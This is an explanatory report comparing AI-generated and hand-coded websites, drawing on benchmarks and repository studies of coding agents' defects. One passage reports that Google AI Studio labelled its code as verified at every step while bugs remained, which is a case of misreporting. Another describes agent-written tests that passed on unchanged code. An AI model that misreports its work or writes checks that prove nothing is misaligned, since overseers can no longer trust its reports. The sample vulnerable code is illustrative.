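# Reliability of AI-generated software, and hand-coded versus AI-generated websites

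## What is a generated website, and what would make it reliable?

A generated website is one whose source code a language model wrote in response to a written request. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they can write code as well as prose. A small business that needs a website also has older options. The owner can hand-code the site, which means writing the source code without a model producing any of it, or pay a developer to do so. A website builder such as Wix is a hosted service that assembles a site from templates or prompts and runs it for a fee. A content management system such as WordPress lets the owner change pages without editing the code.

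Advocates of generation say a model can now build such a site from a description so cheaply that paying a person to code it no longer makes sense. Sceptics say a generated site can look finished but still expose customers' data, shut out disabled visitors or be too hard for the next person to change.

*Small business owners are ditching web developers for AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) makes the advocates' claim in its headline, and *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) makes it more carefully. Willison, a software engineer with some 25 years' experience, writes that Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, can build whatever software a person can imagine and clearly describe. That claim depends heavily on how clearly the person describes the software. In *AI, make the website good* (2026), Leatherman, who makes a website generator for developers, grants that AI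 tools have produced more software but doubts that it is better. Demand for websites is clear. A survey by Clutch (2025), a directory of agencies for hire, found that 83% of small businesses had a website, up from 64% in 2018. Clutch credits both template-style builders and AI, so the rise does not show what AI alone contributed.

### The parts of a website

In the browser, a page consists mostly of HTML files, which hold the text and its structure, CSS stylesheets, which set the appearance, and JavaScript files, which handle behaviour such as opening a menu or checking a form before the visitor sends it. These files sit on a web server, a computer with a permanent internet connection that most site owners rent from a hosting company. The browser requests a file, and the server finds it and sends it back, as explained in *What is a web server?* on MDN, a reference site for web developers.

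A site that does only this is static. Every visitor gets the same files, which is enough for the bakery's address, opening hours and photographs. If the bakery wants customers to log in, order a cake and look up past orders, the site has to be dynamic. A program on the server receives the request, reads the right records from a database, puts them into an HTML template and sends back the page. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use, does not link one request to the next, so the server's code must keep a session, a record that ties a browser to a logged-in customer. It must also enforce access control, the rules on who may read or change which data. MDN calls a dynamic site "dramatically more challenging" to build and advises beginners to start with a static one.

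Making a dynamic site reliable is a different problem from making a static site reliable, not just a bigger one. Everything on a static page is meant to be public, and the owner can check it by looking at the page. On a dynamic site, the right response depends on who sent the request, and an owner who logs in to test the site sees only the owner's version. Some sites fall in between, such as a static page whose contact form sends messages to an outside service.

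Almost all dynamic sites rely on code that someone else has already written. A content management system is a dynamic site whose general machinery is ready-made. Grinnell College's *Static and Dynamic Websites* explains that such a system keeps content in a database, apart from the code that presents it, so the owner can edit through a control panel. According to MDN's *Introduction to the server side*, even developers who code by hand almost never write the server side of a web application without a framework, which provides code for logins, database access and similar jobs. A hand-coded shop therefore contains a lot of code that its author did not write, and the comparison with a generated shop concerns the part specific to the site.

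### Three generations of tool

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides developers' AI tools into three generations. The first is autocomplete, which suggests code while a programmer types and spread widely with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. Interactive agents followed from early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent edits files and runs the code while the developer watches and approves. Unattended agents came soon after, and GitHub introduced its own on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns one a task and comes back later to a set of proposed changes. The boundary between the two kinds of agent is loose, because products such as Claude Code and Codex work either way.

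Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for traces of agents. They estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted agents by February 2026. That estimate covers programmers. Demirer and colleagues leave out Replit and Lovable, which generate software mainly for people who do not program. The largest samples therefore mostly exclude people like the bakery owner.

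A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools. Suppose the task is to add a page where customers can see their past orders. The agent program sends the model the task, some standing instructions and a list of tools for reading files, searching, editing and running tests. The model replies with a request, perhaps to read the file that handles orders. The program carries out the request, adds the output to a running record, and sends the whole record back, because the model retains nothing between calls. After a few rounds of reading, the model proposes an edit. The program runs the tests, one fails, and the program adds the error message to the record so that the model can use it for the next edit. The loop ends when the model replies that the task is complete or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

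In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a minimal agent called Ark to document this machinery. The loop takes up 18 of the program's 1,471 lines. The largest file, at 346 lines, checks and repairs the edits that the model proposes. Valente also had to instruct the model to read each file before changing it, because it had sometimes edited files it had never opened. With GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, Ark solved 8 of Valente's 10 small maintenance tasks.

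The loop's weakness is that some errors never enter the record. The model can respond to a crash or a failed test because each produces a message, but a page that displays another customer's orders produces none unless someone has written a test for that case. Robbes and colleagues call a project's tests highly valuable to an agent for this feedback, and add that developers may also ask the agent to write them. The same misreading of the request can then end up in both the code and the test.

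### Vibe coding and supervised use

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post, which Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) reproduced the same month. Karpathy described accepting every change without reading it, pasting in error messages without comment, and asking for random changes until a stubborn bug went away. He called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". By 19 March, Willison (2025) was objecting in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that people used the term for any code that a model had helped to write.

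Two short entries on the website of Martin Fowler, an author on software design, distinguish two ways of programming with AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reserves the term for building software by prompting, trying the result and prompting again, without looking at the code. *Agentic Programming* (2026) covers the supervised practice, in which a model writes the code while people review it, examine the test results and stay responsible for what the software does. The main difference is whether anyone reviews the code, so a professional who has not typed a line in months may not be vibe coding at all. The bakery owner who cannot read code is vibe coding however much care they take, unless they hire someone to review the code.

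Professional practice has also shifted. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (May 2026), Willison still calls it "grossly irresponsible" to vibe code software that handles other people's information, but admits to no longer reviewing every line an agent writes, even for software in real use. Willison compares this to relying on another team's service after reading only its documentation, but is uneasy with the comparison because a team has a reputation to lose and Claude Code does not. Each unreviewed success also makes it easier to trust the agent at the wrong moment. "Supervised" therefore covers a wide range of practice, and a study of supervised code is hard to interpret unless it records how much of the code people read.

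### Changes, smells and defects

Programmers keep a project's code and its history in a repository. A commit is a recorded set of changes to that code. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, submitted for review before it joins the project, and a revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. Researchers rely on these records because agents often leave marks in them, such as a line that names the agent as co-author of a commit. Users can switch these marks off, and autocomplete leaves none, so counts based on them miss some generated code.

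Not every fault in code stops it from working. A code smell is a pattern that works but makes the code harder to understand or change:

```js
function cartTotal(items) {
  let sum = 0;
  for (const item of items) sum += item.price * item.quantity;
  return sum < 50 ? sum + 4.95 : sum;
}

function invoiceTotal(items) {
  let sum = 0;
  for (const item of items) sum += item.price * item.quantity;
  return sum < 50 ? sum + 4.95 : sum;
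}
```

Both functions add a delivery charge of 4.95 to orders under 50, and both return the right total today. When the bakery raises the charge, someone has to know that it appears in two places. If they change only one, customers will see different prices in the basket and on the invoice.

A defect is a fault that makes the software behave wrongly:

```js
app.get("/orders/:id", requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
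  const order = await db.findOrder(req.params.id);
  res.json(order);
});
```

This code sends a logged-in customer the order whose number appears in the web address, without checking that the order belongs to them. Anyone with an account can change the number and read a stranger's name, address and purchases. A site owner who tests the page with their own order won't notice the problem, because the page will show what they expected.

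Static analysis, in which a program checks source code for known faults without running it, usually finds the duplicated function. It often misses the fault in the order page, because each line there is ordinary and the mistake is a missing line. Many measurements of generated code come from static analysis, so they overrepresent the faults it can detect.

Technical debt is the extra work that quick changes to code create later. Reducing it takes work that adds no features, and Ark gives some idea of how much. Valente had OpenAI's Codex agent write almost all of Ark and reviewed everything. Of the 150 commits, 37% reorganised existing code, 32% concerned documentation, 13% added features and 7% fixed bugs. Valente was building a teaching tool and wanted unusually tidy code, so the split is probably not typical.

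### Five qualities

"Reliable" covers at least five qualities, which researchers measure by different methods.

| Quality | What it means for a site | Common ways to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct function | The site does what the owner asked for | Run scripted tests, or have people try each feature |
| Security | Outsiders cannot read or alter what they should not | Scan the code for known weaknesses, or attack the running site |
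| Maintainability | Someone, often not the author, can correct, extend or adapt the code | Count smells with static analysis, or time developers who change the code |
| Accessibility | Disabled people can use the site | Check pages against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) |
| Speed of loading | A visitor soon has a usable page | Time page loads in a test browser or for real visitors |

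A site can do well on one of these qualities and badly on another. The order page works but is insecure, and the duplicated totals are correct but awkward to maintain. If the bakery's menu is one large photograph, it looks right to the owner, but a blind customer's screen reader has no text to read aloud and a customer on a slow phone connection has to wait for the picture. An owner who clicks through the site tests only whether it works correctly, and tests that only partly. *Vibe Coding* identifies correctness, security and maintainability as the main problems with unread code. General writing about AI and code pays less attention to accessibility and speed, though for a static page they may matter more than anything except the accuracy of the text. For a shop with customer accounts, security matters most.

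The five criteria apply equally to hand-coded sites. Leatherman defines craft as caring about the quality of the result, whatever tools were used. A failure rate for generated sites supports the sceptics only if comparable hand-coded or template sites fail less often on the same test.

### The age of the evidence

Most measurements of generated code date from 2025 and 2026, and the tools changed several times in that period. Willison counts three jumps in the twelve months to November 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was the first model with which Claude Code generally got Willison's everyday tasks right by default. Claude Fable 5, in June and July 2026, could work through most problems given a goal and the right tools. In September and October, newer models became good at 3D modelling and at making games that people enjoy. This is one expert's judgement, not a measurement, but it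 shows how quickly studies go out of date. The data of Robbes and colleagues end on 21 February 2026 and Demirer and colleagues published on 27 May, both before Fable 5.

The model matters as well as the date. Valente first ran Ark on two freely downloadable Qwen models, which often failed to follow the agent's required format or produce usable edits. Valente then switched to GPT-5.4 mini, which was steadier.

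In a trial from early 2025, experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI, a result that advocates discount because the tools were old. *Let’s talk about LLMs*, an April 2026 essay by a developer of database-backed web applications, replies that advocates have announced the decisive leap many times before, so the earlier announcements must have been wrong. It adds that reports of uneven gains and declining stability have persisted across model versions. The reply has some force, because a new release does not by itself refute an old finding. But it assumes that only one leap can be real, when tools can improve in several steps and a fault that survived two of them may not survive the next. Only rerunning the same test on the newer tool can settle the matter, and few researchers have done so. Until they do, a failure rate describes only the tool as it was when tested.

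## How often does generated web software do what was asked?

The best coding agents now pass roughly four in five of researchers' functional tests when they build small web applications from a clear written description. That figure is an average over tests, so the share of applications that work from start to finish can be much lower.

### How the tests work

To test whether generated software works, researchers describe what an application should do, have an agent build it, and check each feature. Two agents given the same description will organise their code differently, so a test that calls one agent's code directly will not run on the other's. *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* (Krishnan, 2025) describes how the benchmark's developers ran into this problem. They could have specified the code's structure in advance, but no real user would do that. Instead, they had a second AI agent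 open the finished application in a browser and click through it as a customer would.

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) has 100 specifications, each a short description in non-technical language. A language model drafted them and product managers edited them. The software they describe includes personal tools such as a habit tracker, products that someone starting a business might build, and internal company tools. The published scores come from 50 of the 100 specifications.

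An agent works alone on each specification for up to five hours or 1,000 turns. Before it starts, the researchers set up a database with a login service, a payment service in test mode and a mail server for test messages. They also specify which programming frameworks to use. The agent can test its application in a browser.

The browser agent then runs between 6 and 23 tests on each application. A test is a sequence of steps that a user might take. On a social media site, for example, the agent might create an account, publish a post, comment on it and sign out, marking each step as a pass or a fail. Until November 2026, an application passed a test if at least 90% of the steps succeeded, so it could fail one step of a ten-step test and still pass. An application's score is the percentage of tests it passes, and an application that does not start scores zero. The model's score is the average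 across the 50 applications.

An AI grader can make mistakes, so Tran and colleagues had three people check 18 applications by hand, 1,401 steps in all. The people agreed with one another on 89% to 94% of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the benchmark's grader at the time, agreed with them on 86%, while GPT-5.2 agreed on only 36%, so the choice of grader can change a score substantially. Human testers can make mistakes too. Krishnan notes that the browser agent was often more persistent than they were and found features they had marked as missing.

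### The scores in 2026

In March 2026 Tran and colleagues reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 61.8%, the highest of 16 models. By October, nine recent models from the public leaderboard, including the leader, scored from 86.17% to 92.39% (Malo, Yu and Qiu, *The Customer Is the Builder*, 2026).

The current leaderboard, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), has lower scores because the company changed the grading on 23 November. An application now passes a test only if every step succeeds. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.52%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 80.88% and Gemini 4 Neon at 80.23%. Vals AI re-graded the applications that each model had already built, so the drop came from the new grading. It also added a second model that reviews every failed check and discards those caused by grader error. This should have raised scores, but they still fell, so many earlier passes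 must have contained a failed step.

The March paper has the best breakdown of what goes wrong. In applications that started, 47% of failed tests failed because the agent had left out a specified feature. Another 20% failed on sign-up, login or user roles, and 15% failed because the application blocked an action it should have allowed. Outside services made the job much harder. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 71% on applications that needed none and 30% on the seven that needed both payments and email. An online shop for the bakery would need both. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap, but there is little reason to think they have closed it.

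Tran and colleagues did not have human developers build the same applications. Krishnan writes that independent developers should be able to pass every test, but this was a design aim and nobody measured whether they could. The scores therefore measure how far agents fall short of the specification, but not whether a freelancer with the same page of instructions and the same five hours would do better.

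### Why an average of 92% does not mean that 92% of sites work

Suppose the bakery's shop has ten functions that have to work, such as registering, ordering, paying and cancelling. If each works 92% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten work is 0.92 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

If a shop has ten functions and each has a 92% chance of working, independently of the others, about 43% of such shops would work completely. That share falls to about 22% at 86% per function (0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.22) and to about 17% at December's top score of 83.5%. With twenty functions at 92% each, only 19% of shops would work completely.

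Independence is a strong assumption, because the same average can result from very different distributions of faults. If 100 shops have ten functions each and an average of 92% of them work, 80 of the 1,000 functions are broken. When all 80 faults are in eight shops, the other 92 shops are perfect, but when each fault is in a different shop, only 20 are.

| Average share of functions that work | Perfect shops if faults cluster as much as possible | Perfect shops if faults are independent | Perfect shops if faults spread as widely as possible |
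|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92% | 43% | 20% |
| 86% | 86% | 22% | 0% |

In practice, faults cluster in particular applications. The top five models in March passed about 56% of tests on average, with 8.8% of their applications passing every test and 12.8% passing none. Each application had nine or ten tests, so if faults were independent, fewer than 1% of applications would have passed every test and almost none would have failed them all.

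One reason is that functions depend on shared parts. If login is broken, every test that begins with a login fails, and if the pages cannot reach the database, almost every test fails. Krishnan also saw early decisions, such as the choice of code libraries, cause errors much later in a build. The specifications also differ in difficulty. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 82% on the easier applications and 13% on the eight hardest.

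So 43% is probably too low an estimate of the share of perfect shops at a 92% average. It is hard to say how much too low, because the clustering may be weakening. Tran and colleagues found that better models improved mainly by producing fewer applications that scored zero. If that has continued, the remaining faults in late 2026 are more often single broken features in applications that otherwise work, and independence is a better approximation than it was in March. Such faults are also worse for an owner, because a broken cancellation button may go unnoticed until a customer complains, while anyone will notice a shop that does not load.

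### When the agent has to join the parts itself

Malo and colleagues point out that the prepared environment removes some of the set-up work that a customer would face. This matters less for an owner who uses a website builder, which handles much of the set-up. An owner who copies code from a chatbot and rents a server has to connect the database, the login service and the payments.

*SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger systems with more parts to connect. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that companies rent and use online. Each of the 30 tasks asks an agent to rebuild the functions of an existing open-source product from a requirements document that averages 4,363 lines. A second document settles details that the requirements leave open. This environment is also partly prepared, with databases and system packages installed, but the agent has to write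 the pages, server code and permission rules and get them all running together. Ren and colleagues ran 5,370 checks in order of dependency, skipping any that depended on a failed check.

Eight models were tested in two agent programs, Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 20.68%. The average was 11.64% in Claude Code and 9.26% in OpenHands. Commerce and finance, the category closest to an online shop, had some of the lowest scores. Opus 4.7 scored 15.65% there in Claude Code, and every other model scored below 7%.

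Ren and colleagues also examined 480 parts of the systems that two of the agents built. In 63.5% of them the software never ran stably, and in another 32.1% it was reachable but had large pieces missing. Only 3.8% got far enough for the business rules to be the main problem. Some agents stopped too soon. GPT-5.4 in OpenHands averaged 36 steps and about seven minutes per task, though the documents were thousands of lines long, and scored 7.44%. More steps alone did not help either, since MiniMax M2.7 took 279 and scored 6.78%.

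These numbers are from May 2026, before Claude Fable 5 and the models that followed it. Vibe Code Bench scores rose quickly over the same months, so the best current agents would very likely score higher. The comparison also favors human work. The researchers wrote the requirements and tests from the original products and revised any task whose original failed, so the human-written code was guaranteed to pass. Small business sites don't need a 4,363-line requirements document, but the agents failed mostly in getting the parts to run together, and that problem probably carries over to smaller sites.

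### Passing the tests and meeting the need

Benchmarks usually check only whether code passes tests, but in real projects someone must also decide whether to accept it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference between passing tests and being accepted in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench gives a model a real problem reported in an open-source project and grades the proposed fix with the project's own tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes join a project, to review 296 fixes by AI agents as if they were ordinary pull requests.

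Maintainers' judgments vary, so METR also had them review human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%. After METR adjusted the agents' results for this baseline, the approval rate was still 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the automated tests. On pytest, a testing tool for Python, the gap was 43 points.

METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

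The 24-point gap does not mean that 24% of the fixes were broken, because maintainers also turned down fixes for poor code quality, and the agents could not revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and the projects were programming tools and libraries, not websites. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from real pull requests can also be too strict, rejecting working solutions that differ from the particular change the tests were written to check. Even so, METR's result is good evidence that the pass rate alone overstated how much of the agents' work was ready to use.

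The biggest difference between a website passing tests and meeting its owner's needs probably comes from requirements the owner never wrote down. Vibe Code Bench deliberately excludes these by testing only features that appear in the specification or clearly follow from it. The bakery owner might ask for online cake orders and forget to mention that the shop closes on Mondays, that two customers should not be able to buy the same last cake, or that deleting a customer's account should not delete the sales records needed for tax. An agent has to guess at these. The second document in SaaSBench exists to cover such details, including exactly what happens when a user deletes something.

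Krishnan describes the Vibe Code Bench specifications as longer than the shorthand prompts people type into vibe coding tools, so real owners may well give an agent less information than the benchmark does. But an owner can try the site and ask for changes, which the benchmark does not allow. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes such an exchange for a database application of medium complexity. Google AI Studio, running Gemini 3.8 Flash, labelled its code as verified at every step, yet the researchers kept finding errors in both the design and the code. After repeated rounds of testing and prompting, they considered the application free of bugs. However, they had a written method for finding errors, which an owner who tries the site for ten minutes lacks. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 58.88% on the December leaderboard, so a stronger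 model might have needed fewer rounds.

Some requirements do not show up in a browser test. Tran and colleagues did not check their applications for security weaknesses, so a shop with the insecure order page shown earlier could still get full marks.

### When the agent writes its own tests

Agents also test their own work, which seems to help. Across the 16 models in the March paper, those that opened their applications in a browser more often scored higher, with a correlation of 0.72. GPT-5.2 did so about 26 times per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex did so about 9 times and scored 37.9%. A correlation across 16 models cannot show that the checking caused the better scores, but that is plausible given how agents use error messages.

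An agent that tests its own code is unlikely to catch a misread request. If it takes "free delivery over 50" to mean the total after the delivery charge, it will probably write a test that expects the same thing. Models may also be worse at finding subtle bugs than at writing code. In Salesforce's *VIBEPASS*, models that scored above 90% on standard code-writing tests struggled to find and fix subtle bugs.

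*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster and that maintainers had accepted. For 17 of the 28 changes with usable tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show that the change had worked. Nearly half of the accepted changes altered the software's behaviour on inputs the tests never reached.

Writing the test first and watching it fail is a partial remedy. A test that fails before the feature exists and passes afterwards does at least detect the feature. The Ruby on Rails (2026) project, which maintains a framework for web applications, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without prompting, wrote the failing test before the code more than twice as often as after it. Writing the test first would not help in the delivery example, because the agent would write the wrong test and then write code to match it.

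## What defects does generated code carry into real projects?

Benchmarks test new applications that nobody will use, but much generated code goes into software that people already depend on, and its share is growing. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) collects the figures that companies give. Google reports that AI produces 75% of its new code, Microsoft puts AI's share of its codebase at close to 30%, and Meta wants agents to handle half of its development by late 2026. In a survey of more than 200 technology decision-makers, 67% said that agents write over half of their organisation's weekly code. These figures are hard to compare because new code, a whole codebase and "development" are different totals. They also measure only the amount of generated code, not its quality.

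In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the problems that AI-generated code leaves in the projects that accept it. They write that Google and Microsoft both reported in 2025 that AI wrote over 20% of their new code.

### What 302,579 commits added

Liu and colleagues searched GitHub activity from January 2024 to March 2026 for the marks that coding tools leave on their commits. They kept projects that had at least 100 stars (user bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity) and contained Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code. They found 302,579 commits made with GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin across 6,299 projects.

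The researchers ran static analysis on each changed file as it stood before and after the commit. They used ESLint for JavaScript and TypeScript, Pylint for Python, and Semgrep to search for insecure patterns. They counted an issue as introduced only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed, which excluded old issues that the commit had only moved to a different line. They then looked for each introduced issue in the project's latest version.

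| Type of issue | Issues introduced | Share of all issues | Commits that introduced at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness faults | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security faults | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 |

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one detected issue, and those commits averaged more than 17 each. Only about one commit in 180 introduced a correctness fault. The share of commits with an issue ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, but people use the AI tools for different work, so these rates aren't a ranking of quality.

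AI commits also removed 439,817 code smells from old code, slightly more than they added. But they added more correctness faults than they removed, and introduced about 1.5 security faults for each one they fixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that removing smells follows simple, repetitive patterns, while correctness and security depend on how the whole program behaves.

Of the 464,900 issues that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version. The rate did not fall steadily with age. It was 21.3% for issues less than three months old, 28.2% at three to six months, 19.4% at six to nine months and 22.8% after nine months. A surviving code smell may never matter, though, and static analysis cannot show whether it slows later work.

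### Faults that look right

Firecrawl is a popular open-source tool for collecting the contents of web pages. In one commit Devin added an argument to a function call. Simplified, the result looked like this:

```python
async def generate_text(self, url, max_urls=None, full_text=None):
    return await self.start_job(
        url,
        max_urls=max_urls,
        full_text=full_text,
        cache=cache,
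    )
```

The lines inside the call are meant to pass on values that the function has received. The function receives `url`, `max_urls` and `full_text`, but no `cache`, so the last line refers to something that does not exist. Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so the program starts normally, its other functions work, and only someone who calls this one gets an error. The maintainer took 42 days to remove the `cache` argument.

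A reviewer reading the call sees matching pairs of names, and `cache=cache` fits the pattern. To find the fault, the reviewer has to notice that `cache` is missing from the first line. A demonstration exposes the fault only if it runs this function. Undefined names of this kind made up 23,856 of the 28,931 correctness faults. They are a natural mistake for a tool that writes plausible lines without always checking them against the surrounding code.

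ArchiveBox, which saves copies of web pages, had a quieter problem. Claude Code had changed the way it loads stored information:

```python
try:
    with open(path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

The program tries to open and read a file. If anything goes wrong, it does nothing and carries on. The data is then missing and no message explains why, although the code looks careful because a damaged file won't crash the program. A demonstration normally uses a good file, so the last two lines never run. If the bakery's shop loaded its closing days this way, a damaged file would let customers order cakes for Christmas Day, and the owner would have no error to look up. The block would also hide the failure from a coding agent, which relies on error messages to correct its work.

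ArchiveBox's developers replaced the block within hours, in a commit that addressed review comments. But overly broad error handling was the most common issue in the study, with 41,374 cases.

Security faults can pass a demonstration in the same way. In Data Formulator, a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote code that inserted a table name supplied by the user directly into a database query. The code works with an ordinary name, but an attacker could type a database command instead. The fault stayed in the project for several weeks.

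### How far to trust the count

The study's biggest gap is the lack of matched human commits. Programmers also leave unused variables and swallow errors, so the 9% figure alone doesn't show whether AI commits are better or worse than ordinary practice. Liu and colleagues had a fair reason to leave out a comparison group, because many developers use AI without leaving a trace and a supposedly human sample would include AI code. Still, the study describes the debt in AI commits without showing that AI caused more of it than human programmers would have.

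The sample is also limited to tools that mark their commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for several kinds of trace left by AI tools. In its December 2024 data, Copilot's settings file appeared in 92,276 projects, yet Copilot had marked fewer than 0.5% of commits. Cursor's file appeared in 28,909 projects, but its commits carried no mark. OpenAI's Codex was the largest agent by pull requests but was very hard to detect from commits, and Liu and colleagues have no results for it. Their Copilot figures probably come mostly from its agent, which does mark its commits, so they are weak evidence about autocomplete. Nobody knows which way this biases the results. Developers who declare AI use may be more careful than others, or they may give AI larger jobs.

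Static analysis would not detect a delivery charge applied to the wrong orders, so the 6% share for correctness faults includes only those the checkers could find. The true share of code that does the wrong thing is unknown.

The checkers also raise false alarms. Two of the researchers inspected 99 randomly chosen issues and judged 85.9% of them real. If that sample is typical, about 416,000 of the 484,366 issues were genuine. The labels for whether an issue had survived were right in 84.8% of the same cases, so the 22.7% survival rate is approximate too. Issues that didn't survive weren't necessarily fixed, because an issue also disappears when someone deletes or rewrites the file.

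An issue counted as new only if it was on a changed line, but an old issue counted as fixed if it disappeared from anywhere in the file. This difference favors the tools and could explain the small net reduction in code smells. Even so, new security faults still outnumbered fixed ones.

The data end in early 2026. About half of the commits come from the last three months, mostly after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, but none of the data come from Claude Fable 5 or any later model. A newer model may well leave fewer undefined names. There is less reason to assume that the balance on security has changed, since that depends on how the parts of a whole program work together.

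### Fewer flagged bugs in short exercises

Researchers can get a cleaner comparison by giving a model tasks that people have already solved. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) used APPS, a collection of 10,000 Python exercises from programming websites, each with human solutions. The exercises range from introductory to interview to competition level. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote solutions under three conditions: with the question alone, with human solutions to the same question in the prompt, and after extra training on 240 examples. SonarQube, another static analysis tool, checked all the solutions.

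The generated solutions had far fewer flagged bugs at every level. In all three conditions, the odds of a flagged bug were less than 2% of the odds for human solutions. On the competition exercises, however, human solutions had the smallest share of issues that SonarQube rates "critical". That label may overstate how serious an issue is, since the researchers' own example is an unused import of a standard library, which is untidy but harmless there.

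The researchers also ran 15 solutions from each group. All the human solutions passed their test cases. GPT-4o's pass rate was 53% when given only the question, 87% when also shown human solutions and 47% after the extra training. The model with extra training had the cleanest code by SonarQube's measures but the worst pass rate. SonarQube's bug count covers only patterns it recognises, so a short program can have no reported bugs and still print the wrong answer. Fifteen solutions is a small sample, and the human solutions were probably on the website because they worked, but the contrast is a clear reason not to treat a static analysis score as a measure of correctness. *code_transformed* (2025) also found fewer bugs and higher maintainability scores in generated solutions than in human ones.

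### A closer result in real repositories

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the human comparison group that Liu and colleagues lacked. The researchers searched GitHub for comments in which programmers credit an AI tool, such as a note that ChatGPT wrote the function below. For each piece of code credited to AI, they looked for up to two pieces of human code of similar length, in the same language and from the same project, that predated the project's first visible use of AI. They found matches for 36,855 generated functions and other small units, and for 7,471 whole files.

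The two groups were nearly the same on most measures of structure. CodeQL, a static analysis tool for security weaknesses and other defects, raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of generated code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 and 0.52. Generated code had relatively more error-handling faults, which is consistent with the swallowed exceptions in Liu and colleagues' data. In JavaScript, the overall rates were similar, but high-risk alerts were more common in generated code.

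The files with generated code also received more changes later and were slightly more likely to receive a fix. These differences were small after 7 days and clearer after 30 and 90. A few files accounted for most of them. The sample is mainly ChatGPT code that a person chose, probably edited and then labelled, so it is weak evidence about agents that write large changes unattended. The human code was also older by design, which may explain some of the gap in alerts.

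Xia and Miller followed lines of code written by agents and by people in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026, and sorted the commits that later changed those lines by purpose. Later commits replaced agents' lines about as often as human lines, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher for agents' lines. Agents' commits also introduced more security weaknesses. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that agents leave more defects than people do.

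That finding depends partly on how researchers decide what a later commit was for. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, re-ran the designs of five such studies on 854,139 lines from 215 projects. Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant overall difference within projects, but the result on corrective changes varied with the method for classifying commits. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judges, scoring 0.38 where 1 is perfect agreement, while language models scored about 0.7. Xia and Miller used rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and their method scored 0.94 when one researcher checked 100 commits. Their 46% may well be right, but it needs confirmation on other data.

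The kind of work agents do may also affect these comparisons. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers mainly give agents repetitive, well-defined jobs such as documentation, updates to third-party code, and tests. Editing documentation is unlikely to break anything, so a raw comparison with people may make agents look more reliable than they are. That bias may be small, because the study compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people and found only negligible differences in files changed, lines changed, comments and time to merge.

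### Why exercises and real projects disagree

The Firecrawl fault came from a mismatch between a new line and an existing function. It could hardly occur in a coding exercise, which contains everything the solver needs. Real projects are full of such dependencies, and a model can write a line that is good on its own but doesn't fit the existing code.

The human code differs as well. People who solve puzzles on a website want a correct answer and have no reason to tidy up, so style checkers flag many problems in their code. Code in a long-lived project has accumulated years of exceptions and special requests, and its typical faults are those of complicated programs.

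Length affects the results even more. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 functions from open-source projects and had three AI models write each from its description. The generated versions were about half as long. The researchers believe that much of the missing length was error handling, checks on inputs and unusual cases, which a short description rarely mentions. Shorter code gives a checker less to flag and automatically scores better on the standard maintainability index.

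The study's Python figures show how much the choice of measure matters. The model is the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the figures illustrate the problem but do not describe current tools. The density figures are calculated from the study's totals and average lengths.

| Issues flagged in Python code | Human | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Per function | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| Per 1,000 lines | 118 | 95 |
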